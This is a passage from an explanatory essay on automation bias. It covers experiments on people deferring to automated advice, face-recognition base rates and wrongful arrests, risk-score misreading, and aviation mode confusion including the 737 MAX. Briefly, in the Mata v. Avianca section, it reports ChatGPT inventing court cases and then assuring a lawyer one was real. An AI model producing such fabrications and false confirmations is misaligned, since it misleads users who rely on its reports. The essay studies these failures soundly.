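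Skitka tried to separate the two explanations by showing people what both the computer and the gauges reported. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while its gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Another 69 students, who read about a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about the engine, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her simulator study came from weak bias, meaning that the students had failed to look.

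That is reasonable evidence, but the scenarios removed most of what makes the decision hard, because students answered on paper with exact reliability figures and no aircraft to fly. The average for the aircraft scenario also hid two groups, one leaning towards the gauges and the other towards the computer, so some people may be strongly biased even if the biases cancel out across a group. In earlier work by the same researchers, as Jovchevski and colleagues report, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people would follow one when easily visible information contradicted it. When the information took more effort to find, attention seemed to matter more than belief.

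Accidents are difficult to classify too. In the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The faulty displays make this a case of automation bias only if they were evidence that the system was wrong about these particular aircraft. Interviewing the operators may not settle the matter, because the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied tended to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. A record of what people looked at would be better evidence.

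### When checking means doing the work again

Divided attention explains errors on a flight deck better than errors by a radiologist who is only reading one scan. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from several fields and found automation bias in single tasks as well, including cancer detection and the interpretation of heart traces. They suggest that part of the explanation is verification complexity, or how hard it is to work out whether an output is right. The pharmacist can compare two weights in seconds, but a radiologist who wants to be sure that a program hasn't missed a tumour has to read the scan again from the beginning, so the program saves no time. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites the review for an estimate that wrong advice from clinical systems makes a wrong judgement 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so if doctors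 without advice were wrong on 20% of cases, doctors with wrong advice would be wrong on about 25%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an annotation experiment that tested the effect of effort directly. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants could reject a suggestion with one click, while the other half also had to enter the correct figure.

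Those who had to enter a figure let more wrong suggestions through, but they also changed fewer right ones to wrong ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the gap disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. The extra effort therefore made people accept more suggestions without making them less accurate overall. But this was the effort of correcting a suggestion after deciding it was wrong. To test how much the effort of checking matters, an experimenter would have to make the table harder to find or read.

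Participants who began with three wrong suggestions did no better on the later tables than those who began with three right ones. This counts against the idea that people quickly learn from a system's record how much to check it, though working through three tables is very different from using a system on a ward for six months.

People with a more negative view of AI caught more of the errors. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but they were still more accurate overall. This result comes from the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. It also depends on how often the suggestions were wrong. When four out of seven are wrong, a suspicious person will usually be right to reject one. With a system that is right 98% of the time, the same suspicion would lead people to reject many more correct suggestions than wrong ones.

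The kind of error made the biggest difference to whether participants corrected it. They corrected 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They spent almost exactly as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, about 55 seconds, so many of those who accepted an error had probably looked at the table and not recognised the problem. If the catch rate in the worked example fell from 80% to 31%, a check would break even only when the chance of error reached about 6.5%. Teaching these workers the rules would achieve more than reminding them to be vigilant.

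#### Experts with the evidence in front of them

*Stuck on Suggestions* is a test of people who did know the task. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their performance overall. But in about 7% of cases a wrong estimate from the system displaced a judgement that had been right the first time, a rate similar to the 6 to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. (A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.)

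In this experiment, the contrary evidence was in the image people were judging, not on another screen, so it is hard to attribute their errors to not looking. Some errors may be ordinary inconsistency, since a person who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, won't always give the same answer. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much inconsistency to expect.

In their final answers, the experts gave the system's estimate nearly as much weight as their own original estimate. The study treats this as anchoring, in which a number someone has seen pulls their judgement towards it, but notes that it is generally rational to give half the weight, or about that, to good, independent advice. An expert who averages their own estimate with the system's will do better on most images and worse on those where the system is badly wrong. The remedy is to give the system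 less weight on those images. More experienced pathologists, and those more confident in their unaided judgements, relied on the system less.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Frequent failures remind operators to check a program. If the program is consistently right nearly all the time, they can go weeks without a reminder. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people detected far fewer failures of an automated monitoring system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

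An improvement in the system can therefore leave more errors uncaught. Suppose a hospital's program makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and operators check every case and catch 80% of the errors. Four errors get through. A new version makes only 5 errors, but the operators stop checking, so all 5 get through. If each error costs 500, the hospital still saves money overall, because it saves 10,000 on checks and loses only 500 more than before. If each error costs 5,000, stopping is a mistake, because checking the new version would cost 10,000 and catch four errors, preventing losses of 20,000.

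The two situations would feel the same to the operators. In either one, an operator who kept checking would find an error about once in every 250 cases, and the other 249 checks would seem wasted. Operators can't tell from daily use of the program whether their checks prevent a rare disaster or aren't worth making, so somebody has to work that out from the size of the loss and tell them.

A long run of correct outputs also gives people little practice at recognising wrong ones, so they may become less likely to catch errors as errors become rarer. Beck and colleagues suggest that future experiments could place deliberate errors throughout a task to see whether people detect them. A hospital could similarly add invented prescriptions containing errors to its pharmacists' work, provided it removed them before anyone received the drug. The hospital would learn how many errors its pharmacists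 catch, and the pharmacists would have a reason to keep looking. The invented errors would have to resemble real ones, because pharmacists who become good at spotting misplaced decimal points may still miss a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

### Experts and realistic tasks

Skitka's students took part for course credit, and Beck's online workers earned £1.95 for the task. Perhaps they accepted wrong outputs because nothing depended on the answer. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the student results as a warning about the design of modern cockpits, where pilots' own lives depend on what they notice.

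Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, give this objection some support. Among the studies they collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had experts do something unlike their normal work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three combined experts with a realistic task, and these found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that did not find it also used experts on realistic tasks. (The groups add up to ten instead of nine, and the survey lists one study twice, so the exact counts are unreliable.)

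The pattern is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that lack of motivation is the cause. Experts care about the result, but they also know the subject, so checking takes them less effort and catches more errors. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to verify than diagnoses. No study in the comparison changed only people's motivation.

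Beck and colleagues tested the effect of motivation by offering half their participants a bonus for accuracy, but it made no meaningful difference. They infer that participants were already trying hard, and report that some wrote to say they found the task interesting. But the bonus was 75 pence, paid only to the most accurate 10%. That is an average of 7.5 pence per participant, which was probably too little to change anyone's behaviour.

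Better evidence against the objection comes from studies of professionals rather than students, including the pilots in the 1992 engine-fire simulation and the 28 pathology experts. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. One of Mosier's studies found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Still, mistakes in these experiments had no consequences for real passengers or patients.

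Automation bias is probably weaker among experts doing their own work than the figures from students and online workers suggest, though it does not disappear. A rate measured on Mechanical Turk is likely too high for a specialist who will see the patient again next week, but it may be about right for a clerk who approves several hundred automated decisions a day and never hears which were wrong.

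## Misreading scores, matches and silence

An operator can examine an output carefully and still misunderstand what it means. Suppose a detective runs a still from a bank's security camera through face-recognition software, which returns a photograph of a man with the figure 93% beside it. The detective isn't complacent and compares the two pictures carefully, but wrongly takes 93% to be the chance that they show the same man.

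### How a face search produces a name

The detective has run a one-to-many search, in which software compares one face with every face in a database. (A passport gate does something easier, because it compares a traveller with one photograph.) The search has five steps:

1. Image: the software finds the face in the still and corrects for its size and angle. Blur and shadow at this stage make every later step less reliable.
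2. Template: a neural network turns the face into a list of numbers. Its designers have trained it so that two photographs of the same person usually give similar lists.
3. Comparison: the software calculates a similarity score between this template and each template in the database.
4. Threshold: it discards every face that scores below a chosen level. A higher threshold lets through fewer strangers but misses the right person more often.
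5. Candidate list: it ranks the remaining faces and shows them to a person, who decides whether any of them is the man in the still.

The score in the third step measures how alike two templates are, on a scale the vendor chose. If the scale ran from 0 to 5,000 instead of 0 to 100, the software would rank the same faces in the same order. To turn a score into a probability, the detective would also need to know how often strangers score that high, how many faces the software searched, and how likely the man was to be in the database.

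Imagine a database of 10 million faces, and a threshold at which the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The man has a 50% chance of being in the database, and the software has a 95% chance of finding him if he is, which makes 47.5% overall. The search involves 10 million comparisons, nearly all of them with strangers, so on average it returns about 10 false names and 0.475 true ones. The share of returned names that are right is

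0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 10) ≈ 4.5%

The error rate of one in a million and the conclusion that about 95% of the names are wrong are both correct, because the error rate is a share of comparisons, not of names. The table shows that the result depends heavily on the size of the database, even when the software and the 47.5% chance of finding the man stay the same.

| Faces searched | False names expected | True names expected | Share of names that are right |
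|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.475 | 98% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.475 | 32% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.475 | 4.5% |
| 250 million | 250 | 0.475 | 0.2% |

These figures treat all the returned names alike, but the right man will usually score higher than the strangers. If he came top whenever the software found him, the top name would be right in 47.5% of searches of the 10 million faces. That is far better than 4.5%, but the top name would still be wrong in more than half of them.

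Some police forces and passport offices set the software to return its nearest candidates, perhaps the top eight, instead of using a threshold. It then returns eight names even if the right person isn't in the database, so the best match is only the closest face available.

### Whether people catch the false matches

A person reviews the list and could in principle reject all the false matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this. They used real Australian passport photographs and commercial software that searched more than a million faces for the eight most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to say whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, pick the right face.

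Passport officers who used this software in their daily work were right on 48.1% of lists, compared with 47.6% for untrained students and members of the public. Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Officers with many years' service did no better than recent recruits. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%, mainly because they picked the wrong face less often, though they missed the right face about as often as everyone else. The study can't show whether training or talent made the difference, because it included only seven examiners and had no test of their ability from before they took the job.

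Police work differs from this test in several ways. Participants had 18 seconds per list, whereas a detective can take hours, but the passport photographs were much clearer than most camera stills. The software is also more than ten years old. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may be no easier to spot. White and colleagues suggest that people did so badly partly because a search of a million faces turns up strangers who look very much like the applicant.

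The software's answer can also change how similar two faces seem. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no label. Others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and the researchers told them that a computer or another person had made the decision. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels carried no information.

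| Label | Strangers judged to be the same person | True pairs judged to be the same person |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers were about equally good at telling faces apart with and without labels, but a "same person" label lowered how much resemblance they required to call a pair a match. Unlike the students who stopped watching their gauges, these volunteers apparently kept looking. The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement (18%) than a computer's (8%). The effect looks more like ordinary deference to a second opinion than special deference to machines.

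An eight-point difference between the two labels is modest, and the volunteers' answers had no consequences. But a candidate list, in effect, labels every face "same person". The effect may also be larger with poor images, since *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that labels swayed people more when the faces were masked. Telling reviewers to disregard the label may not help much. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* summarises an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants followed labels even after being told to ignore them.

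### An 85% match in Jacksonville

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, learned it was stolen, and went to the sheriff's office. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face-recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville.

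Investigators showed a photo line-up to the buyer and the buyer's brother, and the buyer picked Richardson. Police arrested him in North Carolina. He spent 33 days in jail there and another 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson said he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

According to AfroTech, Richardson's wife, Jasmine Jackson, said an officer told her that her husband "came back as close as 85%" and that this was why the officer had charged him. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor. If Jackson's account is accurate, the officer treated a measure of resemblance as a measure of guilt. Journalists can misread the number too. TheGrio (2026) reported that the software had identified Richardson "with 85% accuracy", which would describe how often the system is right.

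The line-up probably seemed to confirm the match, but it added little. In a lawsuit about a similar case, quoted by Reason, lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explain that the software picks people who look like the culprit, so even a wrongly matched person in a line-up will look like the culprit to a witness. The other photographs don't help, because police choose them to resemble the suspect, not the culprit.

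An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A name from the search of 10 million faces has a 4.5% chance of being right. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time and a close lookalike 40% of the time. A positive identification then doubles the odds, which raises the chance only to about 9%. Suppose instead that the police find evidence unconnected with the face, such as a phone record placing the person at the scene, and that they would find it for 80% of culprits but only 5% of innocent people. That evidence raises the chance from 4.5% to about 43%. Time cards that place the suspect 400 miles away would reduce it to almost nothing.

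Fargo police made the same mistake with Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman they suspected of bank fraud in North Dakota. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, an officer apparently checked the software's match against her driving licence photograph and social media accounts. These could only show again that she looked like the suspect. Her bank records showed that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

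The lawsuit that Reason quotes concerns Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Hoodline's *AI Mix-Up in Jacksonville Beach Slaps Pinellas Sheriff With Wrong Arrest Lawsuit* (2026) reports his lawyers' allegation that investigators treated a similarity score of 93 percent as a near-certain identification. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* sets out their claim that the warrant application left out several facts, including that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant and that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

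If the allegations are right, the police followed the match despite evidence against it, which would be strong automation bias. But officers who misread the score could do the same without deferring to the machine. An officer who believes there is a 93% chance of having the right man will naturally doubt the man's alibi. Reminding the officer to weigh all the evidence would do little good, because the officer has already done so using a wrong number.

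The officer was also poorly placed to learn what the number meant. An employee of one sheriff's office ran the search on a system operated by another, with algorithms from the company Idemia. An officer from a third force swore the affidavit for the warrant.

The ACLU counts at least 15 people whom US police have wrongly arrested since 2019 after a false match, while News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) puts the number at more than two dozen. Both counts cover only known cases, and neither is an error rate, which would require the numbers of searches and correct arrests.

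### Immigration agents and Mobile Fortify

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can run a face search from a phone with an app called Mobile Fortify. The app sends a photograph to Customs and Border Protection, which compares it with government records and returns possible matches with biographical details. ICE does not run the matching models itself. La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both agencies, calls the results advisory and says they are never the only or main basis for enforcement.

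There is much less evidence of how agents treat the results in practice. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that an officer explaining the app to a Wall Street Journal reporter during an operation in Florida said that if someone had been arrested before and their photograph was in a database, "we'll get a hit". The officer's remark doesn't mention that the app can miss someone who is in the database or return a hit for someone who isn't, but one comment is weak evidence about a whole agency. Officials say that agents have used the app over 100,000 times and that it has reduced detentions of people with legal status. A digital rights group says that it has sometimes shown the wrong identity. Neither claim shows how often agents notice a wrong result.

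Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the department relies on human review to avoid classing its AI tools as "high impact", a label that brings extra safeguards. The department does class Mobile Fortify as high impact, so this argument doesn't apply to it. She also argues that a reviewer who has seen the system's answer can no longer judge independently of it. This does apply to Mobile Fortify, and the experiment with labelled faces partly supports it. Comparing a photograph with a person in the street is hard even without a label. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, found that passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs when comparing them with the person presenting the card.

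ICE also plans a version for local police, which could reach more than 1,000 agencies. It would search more than 250 million records, and the officer would receive either a text message not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. With one false match per million comparisons, each search would return about 250 wrong names, so the agency presumably uses a much stricter threshold or keeps only the closest face. An officer who receives a code can't tell which of these methods produced the match, and apparently has no photograph to compare. A wrong match could also carry over into other enforcement tools the officer consults next.

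### The case for face recognition

The software itself is now very accurate under good conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests, recently set an entry requirement for its one-to-many test, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow*. Developers must first show, in a one-to-one comparison of visa and border photographs, that their software misses at most 2.5% of true matches while wrongly matching strangers at most once in a million comparisons. The error rate in the worked example is therefore now the minimum standard for taking part. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that modern software is often much better than the average person at matching faces.

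These tests are less useful to a detective than to a border agency. In NIST's 2026 results, the best developers now have almost the same overall accuracy. Biometric Update's *Foundational ID and biometric binding underpin digital trust* notes that the remaining differences include how well their software handles images taken in uncontrolled conditions, the kind that matter most to police.

The strongest evidence in favour comes from live searches, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watch list of people the police want to find. In a trial, police in Western Australia scanned nearly 1.4 million faces, received 292 alerts and reported nine of them as incorrect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics take on new roles as trust and security demands grow*. About 97% of the alerts were therefore right. Live searches belong near the top of the table above because a watch list is usually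 far smaller than a statewide database. An officer can also ask the person for identification on the spot.

Even these good results are easy to misread. Partway through the trial, the police had recorded eight incorrect alerts and published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the number of incorrect alerts as a share of all faces scanned. But an officer approaching someone after an alert needs to know what share of alerts are incorrect, which at that point was 3.8% (eight of 209).

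Supporters also point to rules that treat a match only as a lead. These rules are sensible, because reducing 10 million people to about ten names greatly helps an investigator who then investigates them. Western Australian police may not arrest anyone on a live alert alone, and a 2024 settlement in Detroit requires independent evidence for a warrant, as Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* explains. The article usefully suggests asking what evidence would still connect the person to the crime without the software's suggestion. In Richardson's case, that evidence seems to be a line-up that the software's suggestion had already tainted.

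Having a leads-only policy does not ensure that officers follow it. The Jacksonville sheriff has said that he would throw out of his office anyone who brought him a face-recognition hit as probable cause. Police in Florence, Kentucky, also had a leads-only policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested in 2024 for a cheque fraud he did not commit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his case against the detective proceed in November 2026, and held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling gives police a reason to look for corroboration, but they will still need to know what counts as corroboration.

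### A high rank and a low risk

Many decision-support systems sort people by risk. For example, a benefits office might have 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 (2%) have received a serious overpayment. A program gives each claimant a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of the claimants at each score. The 1,000 claimants who score 10 include 80 of the 200 who were overpaid.

The ranking is useful because someone with the top score is four times as likely as the average claimant to have been overpaid. But the chance is still only 8%, so a caseworker who reads "10 out of 10" as near certainty will be wrong about 920 of the 1,000 people with that score. People can also mistake a low score for a low risk, when it means only that others scored higher. The patient with the lowest risk score in an intensive care unit may be in more danger than the patient with the highest score on an ordinary ward.

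COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to assess defendants, produces scores of this type. They run from 1 to 10 and rank a defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Ranks also don't show whether overall risk has changed. If overpayments in the imaginary office fell by half, a tenth of the claimants would still score 10, but their average risk would be closer to 4%.

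An office that has kept records can easily fix this by printing beside each score how many out of 100 people with that score had been overpaid. But if caseworkers look for overpayments mainly among people with high scores, the records will undercount overpayments among everyone else, and the figures printed beside lower scores will be too low.

### What silence means

The pharmacist who approved penicillin for an allergic patient took the lack of a warning as an all-clear. Whether that was reasonable depends on how many allergies the program can detect. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 patients are allergic to the drug. Nurses record 40 of these allergies in a field that the program searches and 10 in free-text notes, which it does not search. The program gives 40 warnings and stays silent for the other 960 patients, 10 of whom are allergic. A patient with no warning therefore has about a 1%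 chance of being allergic, down from 5%, so silence is some evidence that the patient is not allergic.

Suppose that some patients come from a clinic whose nurses write every allergy in free text. The program never shows an alert for these patients, and their chance of an allergy remains 5%. The screen looks the same in both cases. The pharmacist can tell them apart only by knowing what the program searches and where the patient's record came from. A pharmacist who knows both knows to read the notes from that clinic.

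The Western Australian trial has a similar gap. Police can count incorrect alerts because an officer speaks to the person and discovers the mistake, but when the system misses someone on the watch list, nobody finds out. The nine incorrect alerts therefore can't show how many people it missed. To measure misses, the police could put volunteers on the watch list, send them past the cameras and count how many set off an alert.

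### Fluent text

A chatbot's answer usually comes without a score or a rank, so people judge it partly by how it reads. This often works with human writers, because people who don't know a subject tend to hesitate, use terms wrongly or leave gaps. Suppose 90% of a junior doctor's correct notes read well, but only 30% of the incorrect ones do. A correct note is then three times as likely to read well as an incorrect one, so it makes sense to trust a well-written note more.

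A language model learns to produce plausible text, and its false statements can be as grammatical and detailed as its true ones. If nearly all its answers read well, whether right or wrong, readers can infer almost nothing about accuracy from how well an answer is written. After a lifetime of reading human authors, people may find it hard to stop using good writing as a sign of accuracy, because it has served them well.

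In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The decisions had convincing names, dates and docket numbers. One of the lawyers said he had taken the program for a kind of search engine and hadn't known it could make up cases. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and got the answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyer could have looked up one of the citations in a legal database in a few minutes, but he saw no reason to because he misunderstood how the program worked.

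## Not knowing what the system will do, or where it fails

The lawyer who mistook ChatGPT for a search engine had a faulty mental model of it, because he expected it to return only cases that existed. Operators need some expectation of what a system will do because they can't check everything. The pharmacist decides which prescriptions to look into partly by guessing which ones the program handles badly.

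An operator's mental model can be wrong about what a system will do next. A pilot who doesn't realise that the autopilot has stopped holding its altitude and begun to climb will be surprised, even though the autopilot is working as designed, but may learn from it. A mental model can also be wrong about which cases the system fails on. A radiologist may not know that a program misses tumours close to the chest wall. Nothing surprising happens when the program misses one, so the radiologist doesn't get the same chance to learn and may go on missing these tumours for years.

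### Modes and surprises on the flight deck

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds. Mode confusion means being wrong about which mode a system is in, what that mode does or what triggers it. It is one source of automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its operators don't expect. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro names two main causes: inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the state of the automation. A pilot who knows what every mode does can still be surprised if the display doesn't make clear which one is on.

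According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the airline accident most often cited for drawing attention to mode confusion happened at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. While trying to land an Airbus A300, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes an aircraft climb away from the runway. With the autopilot on, he pushed the control column forward to keep descending. On that aircraft, pushing the column in this mode didn't disconnect the autopilot, which kept adjusting the tail to raise the nose. The aviation journalist David Learmount describes the pilot as trying to overpower the autopilot. The aircraft eventually climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

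Learmount also discusses the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The aircraft's computer and the pilots' charts used different conventions for naming navigation points. The crew entered "R", believing it would select a radio beacon near the airport, as it was labelled on the chart. The computer followed the instruction correctly, but in its naming convention "R" was a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned towards Bogotá and later hit a mountain.

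#### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well ordinary airline pilots understood the flight management system, the computers and controls that steer an aircraft along a planned route. The system offered at least five ways to change altitude, and it sometimes changed mode without a command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reached a target altitude.

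Twenty pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. The researchers built the flight around situations they had found to cause trouble when they surveyed pilots and observed training.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
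|---|---|---|
| Aborting a take-off at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will restore take-off power unless the pilot disconnects it. | 16 of 20 left out this step. |
| Leaving the automatic approach to avoid another aircraft | Pressing the approach button again does not cancel the mode. | 7 knew no way to leave it, and another 7 suggested at least one that would not work. |
| Starting the automatic approach | The aircraft won't descend until the pilot has selected a lower altitude. | 8 of 20 skipped this step and didn't expect the aircraft to stay level. |
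| Predicting the mode displays during take-off | Two messages matter, one for each stage of throttle control. | 5 of 20 named both. |

Most pilots had no difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Experience helped with a few of the unusual tasks, but on most tasks the experienced pilots did about as well as the trainees. One pilot told Sarter and Woods afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." They suggest that pilots get by with a few familiar methods and seldom meet situations that would expose gaps in their knowledge.

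Some of the trouble came from the displays. As with the missing allergy warning, the only sign of a problem was that something was absent. When the researchers switched off the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, its indicator disappeared from the screen. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that screen.

The take-off result measures knowledge more than danger, because the pilots described what they would do rather than aborting a take-off. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case, which might have worked. The study was also small and covered only one aircraft type, now old. But these were working airline pilots, and the rule about 64 knots is simple enough to state in one sentence.

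#### What the accident reports add

Twenty years later, a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and academics looked for similar problems in real flights. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers 26 accidents and 20 major incidents. Investigators had identified gaps in the pilots' knowledge in over 40% of the accidents and 30% of the major incidents. The gaps included incomplete understanding of how the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system work together. Pilots made errors in selecting modes in 27% of the accidents, and were overconfident in the automation in about a quarter of them.

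The group warns that these percentages don't apply to accidents in general, because it chose cases that involved control of the flight path. The percentages also lack a comparison with safe flights, where the same problems may be just as common. In the same report, equipment malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents, but trained observers recorded them on 20% of normal flights. The observers probably counted minor faults that an accident investigator would ignore. If most pilots have gaps in their knowledge, as the simulator study suggests, then finding gaps in 40% of accidents doesn't prove that the gaps caused them.

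The group's data from normal flights are more useful on this point. Observers rated how well crews used the automation. When crews were rated poorly and also lacked knowledge, the aircraft was much more likely to stray from its intended path. Crews who called out and cross-checked every mode change, as their procedures required, still sometimes got confused. Those who avoided confusion worked out beforehand what a mode would make the aircraft do, rather than only reading its name from a screen.

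### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but if the sensor reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again.

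The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. A single faulty sensor could therefore activate MCAS repeatedly.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that if the software misfired, pilots would recognise that the tailplane was moving uncommanded and follow the existing procedure of turning off the tailplane's electric motor with two cutout switches. Pilots' experience of earlier 737s could also mislead them, because pulling back on the control column in those aircraft stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but on the MAX this didn't stop MCAS.

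On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, eventually used the cutout switches and landed safely. The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor, as Flight 610. The captain countered the software more than 20 times with the switches on his control column, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. Neither used the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

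Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of the cutout procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after take-off. The crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel that moves the tailplane. They switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people.

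The US National Transportation Safety Board, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that the pilots responded differently on the three flights and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had tested how pilots would react to the tailplane movement, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The crews on these flights also had to deal with a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

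The system was not opaque. Boeing's engineers could have explained its rule to any pilot in a minute, and a pilot who knew the rule could have predicted that the nose would drop again five seconds after the last correction.

But disclosure alone would not have made the aircraft safe. The crew from Bali survived without knowing the rule, and the Ethiopian crew died despite having been warned about the problem. The design was dangerous whatever the pilots knew, because one faulty sensor could cause the software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the readings rise, and regulators also required simulator training. Kahn and colleagues add that leaving pilots uninformed may have broken one of Boeing's own principles, that of designing for crews' past training and experience.

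### Trusting a wrong classification and misreading a right one

The 737 MAX crews didn't know what the software would do. The crews of the US Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq War knew that their software classified objects on radar as friendly or hostile, but they seem not to have known which friendly aircraft it was likely to misclassify.

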